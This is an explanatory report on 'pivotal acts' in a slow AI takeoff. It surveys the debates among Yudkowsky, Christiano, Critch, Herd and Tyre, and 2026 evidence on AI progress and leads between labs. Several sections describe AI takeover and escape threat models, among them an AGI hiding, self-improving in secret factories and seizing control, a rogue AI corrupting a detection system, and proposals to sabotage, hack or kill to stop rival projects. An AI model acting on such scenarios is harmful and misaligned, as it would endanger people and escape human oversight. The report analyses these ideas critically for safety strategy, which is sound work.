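# Pivotal acts in a slow AI takeoff: why stopping other AGI projects by conventional means is hard and dangerous

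## Pivotal acts, slow takeoff and conventional means

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a decisive step by whoever first controls a very powerful AI, usually to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one. If AI improves gradually, the first group to control such an AI will have no overwhelming new tool. It will have to hack rival projects, bomb them or otherwise force them to stop, and then watch the world for new ones. These methods may fail, and may start a war.

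The argument depends on the difference between AGI and superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence might invent something that no state could resist, and the best-known example of a pivotal act, destroying every AI chip in the world, assumes such an invention. An early AGI would be more like a very large staff of capable employees. Its controllers would have to rely on conventional means, which are methods states already have, such as hacking, covert sabotage, air strikes, export controls and surveillance, even if the AI makes them work better. A pivotal act attempted by these means is called a weak pivotal act. In 2024, the researcher Seth Herd explained why such an attempt might go badly.

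### What counts as pivotal

The usual definition comes from *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, set down much of the field's early vocabulary there. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. The entry defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference "a billion years later". The phrase is meant to exclude actions that are merely helpful, not to require a calculation that far ahead. A cure for cancer would be wonderful but would not qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

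Arbital explains the threshold for a pivotal act by comparing ongoing AI research to dealing cards from a deck. The aces are superintelligences, with red ones good and black ones catastrophic. A card would be pivotal if it raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90%. A card that improved the odds of red by a single percentage point, from even to 51%, would be well worth having but would not count as pivotal, since the game would go on much as before.

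Researchers originally used "pivotal" for any event, good or bad, that settled the very long run, but then found that they had no precise term for actions that secure a good outcome. According to Arbital, by late 2021 "pivotal act" had come to mean a good event that settles a win or drastically raises the odds of one, and the bad events were called "existential catastrophes".

Arbital's candidates for pivotal acts include making some people far more intelligent than anyone now alive, running copies of human researchers on computers at enormous speed so that they have time to solve alignment, and using a limited AGI to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. Most people who use the phrase today mean the last of these. In this report, too, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects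 with AI, and nearly always one that prevents others from building dangerous AGI. Arbital counts a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, and a project that had hacked its rivals and then had to police the planet would be close to borderline too.

Stopping every rival for five years is pivotal only if somebody can use that time to make AI safe, or can renew the delay for as long as the work takes. Otherwise it just postpones the same danger by five years.

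Some researchers would rather drop the concept of a pivotal act. They point out that engineers make nuclear power stations safe with many overlapping precautions and hardly ever with one heroic intervention, and they expect AI to be similar. Defenders of the term reply that many helpful measures together may never end the danger. The all-or-nothing framing does seem to fit when the aim is to stop every rival project, because one that escapes may be enough to undo the effect of stopping the others.

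### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a slow takeoff lasts years, with each system only somewhat better than the last.

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by the growth of the world economy instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At today's growth of about 3% a year, output takes some 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history. It is slow in the sense that the world gets a warning. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms everything, someone will build a slightly worse one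 that already transforms a great deal, and many people will own something like it.

Those who expect a fast takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that succeeds it. In the simple version that Williams (2026) gives in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, AI systems automate most of the work of building better AI systems, and this feedback dramatically speeds up progress. Better AI does research faster, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find, so whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. If one doubling of ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before (6 months, then 3, and so on), all the doublings fit within two years. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, progress slows down even if AI is doing all the research.

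There is historical evidence for both fast and slow takeoff. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the case that human-level AI will quickly lead to superintelligence, as argued by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been associated with the fast-takeoff view. Its example is the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go, unlike most intellectual work, has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, so a program can practise against itself without limit.

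Progress has been steadier across broader sets of tests. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines dozens of tests into a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year. Models without that technique had improved by 6 points a year. This looks like slow takeoff so far, with one acceleration. We can't tell from the scale whether a ten-point gain near the top has a larger effect on the world than a ten-point gain lower down.

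### How fast, and how far ahead

The leading project's lead is the time the second project needs to reach the leader's current ability. People often confuse this with the pace of progress. The gap in ability, which is what would matter in a fight, is the lead multiplied by the pace.

At 14 points a year on Epoch's scale, a seven-month lead equals about 8 points. If the pace doubles, the same lead equals about 16. In a fast enough takeoff, a lead of a few weeks could amount to a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in 2014 for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In a slow takeoff, a few weeks would give almost no advantage, and the leader would need to be years ahead to dominate.

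In a slow takeoff, a project with a long lead has time to act more than once and correct its mistakes. A short lead in a slow takeoff is the worst position for a pivotal act, because the rival's AI is then nearly as good as the leader's and is defending the rival.

### The leads at the end of 2026

The lead among American companies is small. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62. These figures come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's article on why American models have pulled ahead again. They cover only released models. Outsiders cannot tell how the unreleased ones compare, and the companies may not know about one another's either.

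How far Chinese models trail the leaders depends heavily on who measures it. The best Chinese model on the same list, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth. It had ranked fourth in the world under the tests Artificial Analysis used until late October, when it added real software engineering, research tasks and more unpublished questions. 祁 finds the change reasonable, arguing that long, independent work is now what counts and that the older tests hid a real difference.

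Earlier in the year the gap had looked trivial. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference at around 3%. Such percentages are a poor guide to the gap because if a test is easy enough for every good model to pass, they will all score about the same, however long the weaker ones took to reach that level.

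The gap is more stable when measured in time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At the older pace of 14 points a year, models would have gained fewer than 5 points in four months. The frontier may therefore have moved faster in 2026, though this inference rests on only a handful of releases.

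None of these leads is fixed, and none depends on the leader alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese AI ability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States. The second part comes from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, a question that matters as much to a company considering a pivotal act. Cutting off the second part would lengthen the lead without attacking anyone, though no one knows by how much.

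Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. If the plan is to stop every rival, a seven-month lead is less useful against thirty of them than against one.

### A less certain slow takeoff

For most of 2026 the evidence favoured gradual progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published a scenario called *AI 2027* in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own group's forecasts in February and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power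 and staff.

In November the group reversed direction in response to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. During an 11-week investigation, METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

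Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI by itself was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. If both arrive on that schedule, they would be months apart, and the takeoff would no longer be slow in any useful sense.

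Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but gives reasons to treat it with care. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and is 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR itself disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches an even more striking result, superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she starts from the same METR report, so her extrapolation does not independently confirm the other forecast. The update warns that it was written quickly and could not settle why its model had been wrong. A slow takeoff has become less certain, but one partly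 redacted study of one company cannot rule it out.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the timing of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, which they expect to be slow, rather than on AI's abilities. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, but see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier systems attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. METR's evidence is also weakest for open-ended tasks.

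The two camps disagree less than it appears, since one forecasts what AI will be able to do and the other forecasts its effects on the world. Both could be right. The first AGI might then design a revolutionary weapon in an afternoon, but its controllers would still need factories, tests and cooperative governments to build it. Software faces fewer such obstacles, so even if ability rises rather fast, hacking might be the first tool available to them, followed by the slower means that states use.

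A faster takeoff also gives rivals more reason to steal. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A single theft could then eliminate a lead that had looked decisive.

### Four questions for every case

Nobody has yet tried to stop all rival AGI projects. States have sometimes tried to stop rivals' weapons programmes and sometimes decided against it. Armed forces have struck data centres, and governments and researchers have drafted plans to restrict AI chips or sabotage AI projects. The same four questions apply to all of these cases.

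The first question is whether the actor could reach every project that mattered. Three companies in one country would be easier to target than dozens of developers in another, and an open-weight model may be on thousands of machines with no single owner.

An attack on a rival AI project may not delay it for long. It can destroy buildings but leave the knowledge of how to rebuild them, and the target may work harder afterwards. Whether the delay is long enough depends on what the attacker needs the time for. If making AI safe takes ten years and an attack delays the project by one year, the attacker will have to attack again several times, each time against a target that has learned from the previous attack.

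Visibility is the attacker's ability to see which projects remain after an attack. An attack gives surviving projects a strong reason to hide, and a hidden project is more dangerous than a visible one. If the attacker cannot see what remains, it cannot tell whether it has gained weeks or years, or when to strike again.

Escalation covers whether the target or its allies struck back and how far the conflict spread. Pursuing the other aims makes escalation more likely, because reaching more projects means attacking more countries, some of them with nuclear weapons, and closer surveillance means intruding on states that may treat the intrusion as an attack. A project could in principle succeed on reach, delay and visibility and still set off the kind of catastrophe it had meant to prevent.

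## The proposal to destroy every AI chip, and the search for a weaker act

The example of destroying every AI chip comes from a written debate in September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who works on AI governance, about how hard alignment would be. Ngo was more hopeful. Yudkowsky thought that even if a lot else went well, there would be only three months to two years in which very few groups had AGI. After that, too many would have it, and somebody would run a system powerful enough to kill everyone. He concluded that one of the first groups would have to use its AGI to stop the rest. As an example, he imagined an AGI that builds nanosystems, microscopic machines that copy themselves, and releases them into the open air to melt every GPU in the world. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the computation for training and running AI.

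Yudkowsky meant this as an example of roughly the right size, not as a plan. He thought a real attempt should use something easier, because machines loose in the open world would meet endless complications, and making an AI handle all of them safely would take a huge amount of alignment work. He told Ngo that he had a more manageable act in mind, but he did not name it. He also said that every act he considered strong enough was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that can get a hearing in politics. He could use the GPU example to discuss that problem openly and, if anyone was outraged, reply, "I don't actually plan on doing that," although the act he did have in mind was also outside the window.

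### What the example assumes

Melting GPUs with nanosystems would reach every chip and take everyone by surprise, which hacking and bombing can't do. A hacker can't damage a computer that is off the network or a chip that is still in its box. A bomber has to know where the chips are, and the first explosion warns everyone who hasn't been hit yet. Airborne machines that copy themselves wouldn't need to know where the chips are, and they could get into a warehouse as easily as a data centre.

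The surprise would still depend on speed. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online discussion of nanotechnology, cites animals as proof that self-contained production can double in one to three days. At that rate, one machine would become a billion in one to three months, and the machines would have to go unrecognised until then.

No one is close to having this technology. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review of the field, found no scholarly papers that use the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for a similar machine. In a later conversation with Ngo about what inventing it would involve, Yudkowsky thought the AI would have to come up with new concepts, and probably new equations, in a field where experiments are too expensive to provide the millions of examples AI usually learns from. He thought AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts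 the shapes of proteins, had done only a small part of the work.

So the AI in the example is superhuman in at least one difficult branch of engineering. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that if ordinary human ability were enough, he would gather the smartest people alive and do it without AI. An early AGI would not have this superhuman ability. If its best tools were robot factories, it would also need mines and ships, and foreign governments could watch all of this by satellite.

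### Stopping new chips

Even if the nanosystems worked perfectly, melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act by itself. The chip factories would remain, their engineers would still know how to make chips, and every government would have a new enemy. The nanosystems would have to stay in the air and destroy new chips as they appeared, while engineers looked for a design that the nanosystems did not recognise as a GPU. Otherwise, the AI's controllers would have to take over the factories, which would mean overruling the countries that own them and is close to governing the world.

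Controlling the factories might not be enough for long either, because better software lets people do more with the chips they have. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient over seven years. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 2,300 in seven years, and it could collect those from old stock. Yudkowsky accepted that a few great powers holding all the training chips could keep control for those seven years if AGI resembled a nuclear weapon, so that nobody was tempted to make it more powerful and everyone knew exactly where the danger began. Even then, he worried that a new approach to AI would eventually force them to control individual GPUs. He saw some hope in the small number of companies that can make advanced chips, because the scarcity of uranium has similarly helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But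 he expected real AGI to earn its owners more money the more powerful they made it, up to some unknown point at which it became catastrophic.

### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

If melting every GPU is too hard, the obvious response is to look for something easier. Yudkowsky argues that there is nothing to find. He made this claim in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

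Yudkowsky's argument starts from an AI that is passively safe, meaning it is too weak to do great harm even if its goals are wrong. Someone then has to name a task this AI can do that would prevent every other project from building a dangerous AGI. If people could do the task without AI, they should be doing it already. If they can't, the AI must be able to do something that skilled people can't, against similarly skilled rivals who will resist. He thinks an AI that powerful can't be passively safe. He calls burning all GPUs "a mild overestimate" of what the task requires.

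The weakest step is the assumption that people would already have done it if they could, since people may be able to do something and still refuse. The online exchange *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* discusses an act that a nuclear power could attempt now, without any AI. One view is that the world would not obviously be better off ten years later. The other is that anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within six months to two years should consider a ten-year delay pivotal, because it would allow five to 20 times as long to solve alignment. Governments don't bomb the factories because it would be monstrous and could start a nuclear war, and most of them don't believe the danger from AI is nearly great enough to justify it. An AI too weak to overpower governments could still change what they believe.

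Other tasks are possible today but too expensive. Ngo suggested monitoring every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never agree to this, and that any monitoring they did agree to would fail once the know-how spread. He added that the AI hardly seemed to matter: "why not go do this now, if it's possible?" One answer is that no government can hire ten million competent analysts, but an early AGI no smarter than those analysts might do their work for the price of the computing. In a slow takeoff, however, rivals would have nearly as much cheap labour and could use it to hide, so the advantage might be small.

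Ngo's other suggestion was to give the most important decision-makers evidence frightening enough to make them slow AI down. Yudkowsky equated this with superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst thing to try to align an AI to do. But the two don't seem equivalent. A company that shows ministers its AI breaking into their own network doesn't need to manipulate them, because the demonstration is real. Getting the ministers to agree with other countries on what to do would be a separate and probably harder problem.

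The argument also leaves a gap between harmless AI and AI that can melt every GPU. An early AGI could spend years in this gap, dangerous if its goals were wrong but able to stop its rivals only by hacking, bombing or threatening them. Yudkowsky expected the whole period around human level to last less than five years. MIRI's list assumes, without showing, that conventional means must fail in that period because the rivals are roughly as strong as the attacker. This is plausible if the attacker's lead is short, but becomes less so as the lead grows.

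Yudkowsky's remaining evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and have not found one. This is some evidence that none exists, but few people have looked. Anyone with a workable plan for sabotaging the world's AI companies would also have good reason not to publish it, just as Yudkowsky did not publish his own preferred act.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic definition of a slow takeoff, thinks the search is a mistake. He argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger through many contributions, none of which has to be decisive. It can speed up alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the risk. It can also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities a hostile AI would need for explosive growth. For example, if other AI systems have already fixed the security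 holes and taken the easy profits, a hostile one will find fewer computers to hijack and less money to make.

Yudkowsky had already objected to relying on AI for alignment research. He told Ngo that the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanosystems. Christiano answers that checking a solution is much easier than coming up with one in almost every field, so researchers could use good ideas from an AI they did not fully trust. He also expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

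Christiano also has a political objection. A company with the power to destroy the world's AI chips could use the same power to dictate a new world order, and he thinks states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. In his view, Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how forcefully they would respond. The objection is even stronger against an attempt by conventional means, which would be slower and give states more time to react.

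Christiano's alternative depends on the pace of progress. AI has to become useful for safety long enough before it becomes catastrophically dangerous for people to make use of it. If AI makes alignment research five times as fast, researchers can do ten years of work at the old pace if that period lasts two years, but only 15 months of work if it lasts three months. The same AI will also speed up the development of more dangerous systems, so safety has to receive a good share of the benefit.

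Christiano expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, of feeling a large impact from AI, and he considers a policy of not building powerful AI very difficult to achieve. But he expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, with no sudden threshold, and thinks weaker systems will already have transformed research before any AI can design advanced nanotechnology. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) identifies takeoff speed as one of the main sources of their dispute.

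The steady progress since 2021 supports Christiano on that point, but the evidence from 2026 is less favourable to him. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up most clearly on tasks with checkable answers, and much alignment research has no easily checked answer. AI might therefore speed up the dangerous work more than the work meant to make AI safe.

Many small contributions may lower the risk of catastrophe without ending it. Suppose they cut the risk from 10% a year to 1%. The risk over ten years then falls from 65% to just under 10%, which is a large improvement. But if the annual risk stays at 1%, the risk over 50 years is about 40%. Christiano's approach works if each year's research and defences make the next year safer. Someone who expects the annual risk to level off, or to rise as AGI becomes cheaper to build, will still want a way to end it.

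### Critch's objection to the plan itself

Most of this debate is about whether a pivotal act would work. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a company does harm merely by planning one. He considers a company that intends to use its AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by hacking them, destroying their hardware, turning the public against them or threatening them. The company has to recruit people willing to do such things, and other organisations will be reluctant to work with it. As it grows and its employees know one another less well, they will start to wonder who might betray the plan. If they do build a powerful AI, they will be under pressure to use it, safe or not, before a competitor can shut them down.

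Rivals are likely to learn of the plan, if only because employees change jobs. Those rivals may then fear for their property, and even for their physical safety if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. Critch expects this fear to make them race harder and take more risks. The company could try to keep the plan secret, but its rivals would then have to guess, and they would find it hard to tell a company preparing an attack from one that isn't. Governments would also have to guess. One that suspects a foreign company of planning to disable its computers has strong reason to bring in its army and start its own project, so a race between companies could become one between states.

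Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured a forcible shutdown, though he did not think the leading AI companies did. He agrees with the people who favour a shutdown that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he does not think the first company must therefore destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that well before AGI, a company will have surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

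He accepts force in some cases, and thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. He just doesn't want AGI companies to plan their use. This addresses the fear of a private company having an arsenal, but a country whose hardware is attacked may not care much who owns the device.

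### A pivotal process

Two months later, Critch set out his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He writes that the world may well need a drastic change of course, but that many institutions can bring it about together, in what he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of pulse devices that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part, but a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all on the world.

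Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there is no weak pivotal act, and takes this as a reason for nobody to attempt a pivotal act alone. In his view, a shared process can change the world step by step and is less likely to alarm everyone. He admits that it would require solving a great many coordination problems, and he does not predict that humanity will manage it.

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky objected that the proposal seemed less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Other commenters pointed out that a rogue AI could attack the detection system through its regular updates or through the data it examines, which the AI itself may have produced. The system would also destroy innocent equipment if it reacted too easily, or miss the AI if it was too cautious. One commenter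 asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. Firing would then be an attack on a nuclear power, even if many institutions had helped to build the device. Sharing the work makes the system more legitimate to those who take part, but not much more legitimate to anyone else.

A more basic reply is that the process may take too long. Another commenter expects that once one group can build AGI, some AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless something decisive happens first. On this view, careful projects are already slower than careless ones, and each added partner or approval slows them further. The commenter compares this with the early months of COVID-19, when American regulators blocked tests that might have been faulty. This prevented any harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A ban on pivotal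 acts could similarly increase the overall risk of disaster, even if it made each careful project less likely to cause one.

The record of international agreements partly supports this pessimism. Governments have not jointly banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them, even though the danger is easy to understand and much less money is at stake than in AI. In the conversation about nanotechnology, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the treaty against biological weapons had no verification provisions because the great powers did not care much about those weapons. The equivalent for AI would be a statement of safety principles that everyone signs and nobody enforces. But he noted that countries did accept verification for nuclear and chemical weapons, and that it worked.

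The speed of takeoff affects both sides of this dispute. In a fast takeoff, there is little time to negotiate, but the leader may soon have an AI strong enough to act alone. In a slow one, governments have more time and see more warning signs, while the leader's AI is weaker. A commenter on Critch's first essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a group with less of one needs more of the other. Yudkowsky's nanosystems are close to the purely technical extreme. A group with an early AGI would be far from that extreme, and would have to win governments over or use against them the kinds of force that governments use against each other.

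## Seth Herd's 2024 argument: hacking rivals, then watching everyone

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Critch were arguing about what to do while nobody knows how to align a powerful AI. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, asks what happens once somebody does know. Herd works on alignment himself and thinks people can solve it, at least for AI that does what its owner wants. But he was no longer sure that he should keep helping, and he asked readers to convince him that he was wrong about what would follow. His argument runs roughly like this:

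1. The first AGIs will obey the people who own them.
2. Takeoff will be fairly slow, so these AGIs won't be able to invent a miracle weapon, such as machines that melt every GPU.
3. To stop their rivals, the owners will have to hack existing projects and then monitor the world closely to prevent new ones.
4. This may fail, or it may escalate to nuclear war.
5. The owners may not dare to try.
6. If nobody tries, AGI will spread to more and more owners, and it will become able to improve itself without human help.
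7. Sooner or later, one owner will order an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever does this first will probably win.

Humanity could then die out or end up under a permanent dictatorship, even though every AGI had done exactly what its owner asked.

Herd expects owners to want obedient AI because they like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. Obedience also seems easier to build, because nobody has to define what is good for humanity, and if the AI misunderstands an order, its owner can stop it and explain again. One commenter pointed out that the leading companies already train their models to resist malicious use, so the models have some values of their own. Another noted that anyone with a copy of an open model can easily remove those values. In a closed model, such training may restrain customers, but the company that owns the model won't be bound by it.

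Herd's account of self-improvement is more speculative. He imagines an AGI with capable robots that builds hidden factories, has them build more factories, and uses the output to make itself smarter and design new weapons. It could put the factories underground or in space to avoid detection. He expects robots good enough for this within ten years. A commenter thought there would first be at least two or three years in which AI could do most tasks as well as most people but could not improve itself in secret. It would still need either a large cluster of commercial GPUs or extremely precise factories, the commenter argued. Herd found this plausible, and worried that people would grow complacent in those years and let AGI spread. Rival projects would also be easiest to find in that period, but the leader's own AI would still be weak.

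Herd compares the owners to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do. People who play it repeatedly can punish betrayal, so they often do better by cooperating. Herd thinks the owners might play only one round, because the winner would leave nobody able to retaliate. He admitted to a commenter that the comparison isn't perfect. An owner with no wish to rule the world would be happiest if nobody attacked, and would attack only for fear that somebody else was about to. Treaties and inspections can reduce that fear, but they would do much less to stop an owner who does want to rule the world.

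Herd himself raises nuclear weapons as a counterexample, since nine countries have them and have so far avoided destroying each other. A commenter suggested that having more nuclear powers might make an attack less attractive, because more countries could retaliate. Herd agreed that this might be true of nuclear weapons, but he thinks AGI may allow subtler attacks that the attacker can expect to survive.

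After the discussion, Herd changed his forecast. He now thinks the first groups to control an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, because the danger of letting AGI spread is so obvious. In the version he hopes for, their government calls for a worldwide moratorium on AGI and promises to share the benefits of its own. It immediately uses its AGI to find and sabotage projects in other countries. If that isn't enough, it uses "minimal force", which might include killing key people and framing anti-AI groups for attacks on infrastructure. Finally, it has the AGI work out how to build a successor that acts for everyone's good.

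Even this optimistic case involves murder and secret attacks on foreign countries. A government that discovered the sabotage would have little reason to believe the promise to share.

### If the first attacker wins

One commenter objected that Herd can't claim both that whoever attacks first wins and that a pivotal act isn't feasible, because winning would mean stopping every rival, which is a pivotal act. If that isn't feasible, somebody will build a new AI and displace the first attacker.

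Herd accepted most of this but replied that an act can be feasible and still difficult. He repeated his worry that a pivotal act in a slow takeoff is likely to be bloody, so decent people will put it off, perhaps until it has become bloodier. By then, he thought, the worst of the AGI owners may be the one who carries it out, because selfish people find it easier to order an AGI to build a secret army.

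I think the reply removes the contradiction, and there is more to be said for it than Herd spells out.

An AGI may be too weak to stop every rival this year, but its successor may be strong enough five years later. Winning is also easier for an owner who is willing to kill people. An attacker who destroys whole cities doesn't have to find each project inside them, and survivors without electricity won't build a new AI. There may therefore be a period in which only a ruthless owner can win.

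But Herd gives little evidence that the worst owner will move first. People who fear a ruthless rival have a strong reason to act before that rival does, and Herd now predicts that they will. The main danger is an early attempt with weak tools if they do, and a late attack with strong tools if they wait. The commenter's objection depends on somebody being able to win outright, so it applies only to the late attack. If the owners of an early AGI can only use it to hack and monitor, they may leave everyone worse off without anybody winning.

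### Attack and defence

A late attack succeeds only if the other AGI owners can't defend themselves. One commenter expected them to defend themselves successfully, because they would also have AGIs and would have far more resources than a single attacker. Herd replied that an attacker who hides can grow exponentially, and the commenter answered that the defenders can do the same.

Suppose a hidden project starts with a thousandth of everyone else's resources and doubles them every month. It overtakes the others after ten months if they stand still, but never does if they also double every month. Herd fears that the others will grow more slowly, because decent people will be reluctant to turn the Moon into a weapons factory. He also thinks that physics favours attack, since it is much easier to set off a nuclear weapon than to build something that withstands one, but he concedes that nobody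 knows the real balance between attack and defence.

Herd writes that Eli Tyre reached a similar conclusion more systematically in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*. Tyre argues that a pre-emptive act is necessary if AI makes possible a weapon that is cheap or easy to build in secret and that favours either the attacker over the defender or the smarter side over the better-supplied one.

To explain the advantage of intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI needs to make up for the difference. If it needs only a few, many ordinary AIs can hold off a brilliant one, but if it needs thousands, even a slightly smarter opponent is extremely dangerous.

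Whether a ban on a weapon can work depends on how hard the weapon is to make. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they are hard enough to make that other countries have been able to limit their spread. If anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, a ban would have little hope of working.

Tyre thinks such a weapon probably will exist, because the defender has to be ready everywhere and an attacker only has to find one weak front. Even if every front favours defence today, the next generation of AI may invent something within months that changes this.

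Historically, attackers have not always won. Tyre reports a reader's objection that Russia could choose any way of attacking Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. He adds that German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the Atlantic in the First World War, but success at sea would not have won Germany the war. He suggests that most aggressors want to take something over, not annihilate it, and that very lopsided conflicts may end too quickly for people to remember them. He isn't sure this answer is sufficient. It may also make a pivotal act look harder, because the aim is to stop AI projects while leaving the rest of a country intact. That is closer to conquest than to annihilation, so a pivotal act would face the difficulties of conquest.

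Tyre also explains only when a pre-emptive act would be necessary, not whether it would work. Such an act can work only while AGI itself is expensive and hard to hide. If the technology favours attackers, the group that struck first will soon be at a disadvantage, because after shutting down its known rivals it has to defend the whole world against any project it missed, and that project can choose where to attack.

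One reader suggested a less drastic policy. A friendly AGI would wait until it could tell that another AGI was hostile, then intervene before that AGI had the resources to do much harm. This would mean fewer attacks on harmless projects, but the friendly AGI's owners would have to monitor other people much more closely.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a July 2025 analysis, identifies another disadvantage for defenders, which is that their AI has to obey the law while an attacker's doesn't. It recommends several layers of imperfect defences, so that one layer may catch what another misses, but finds the overall balance uncertain. This supports Tyre's concern about the choice of front but doesn't show that any particular front favours attack.

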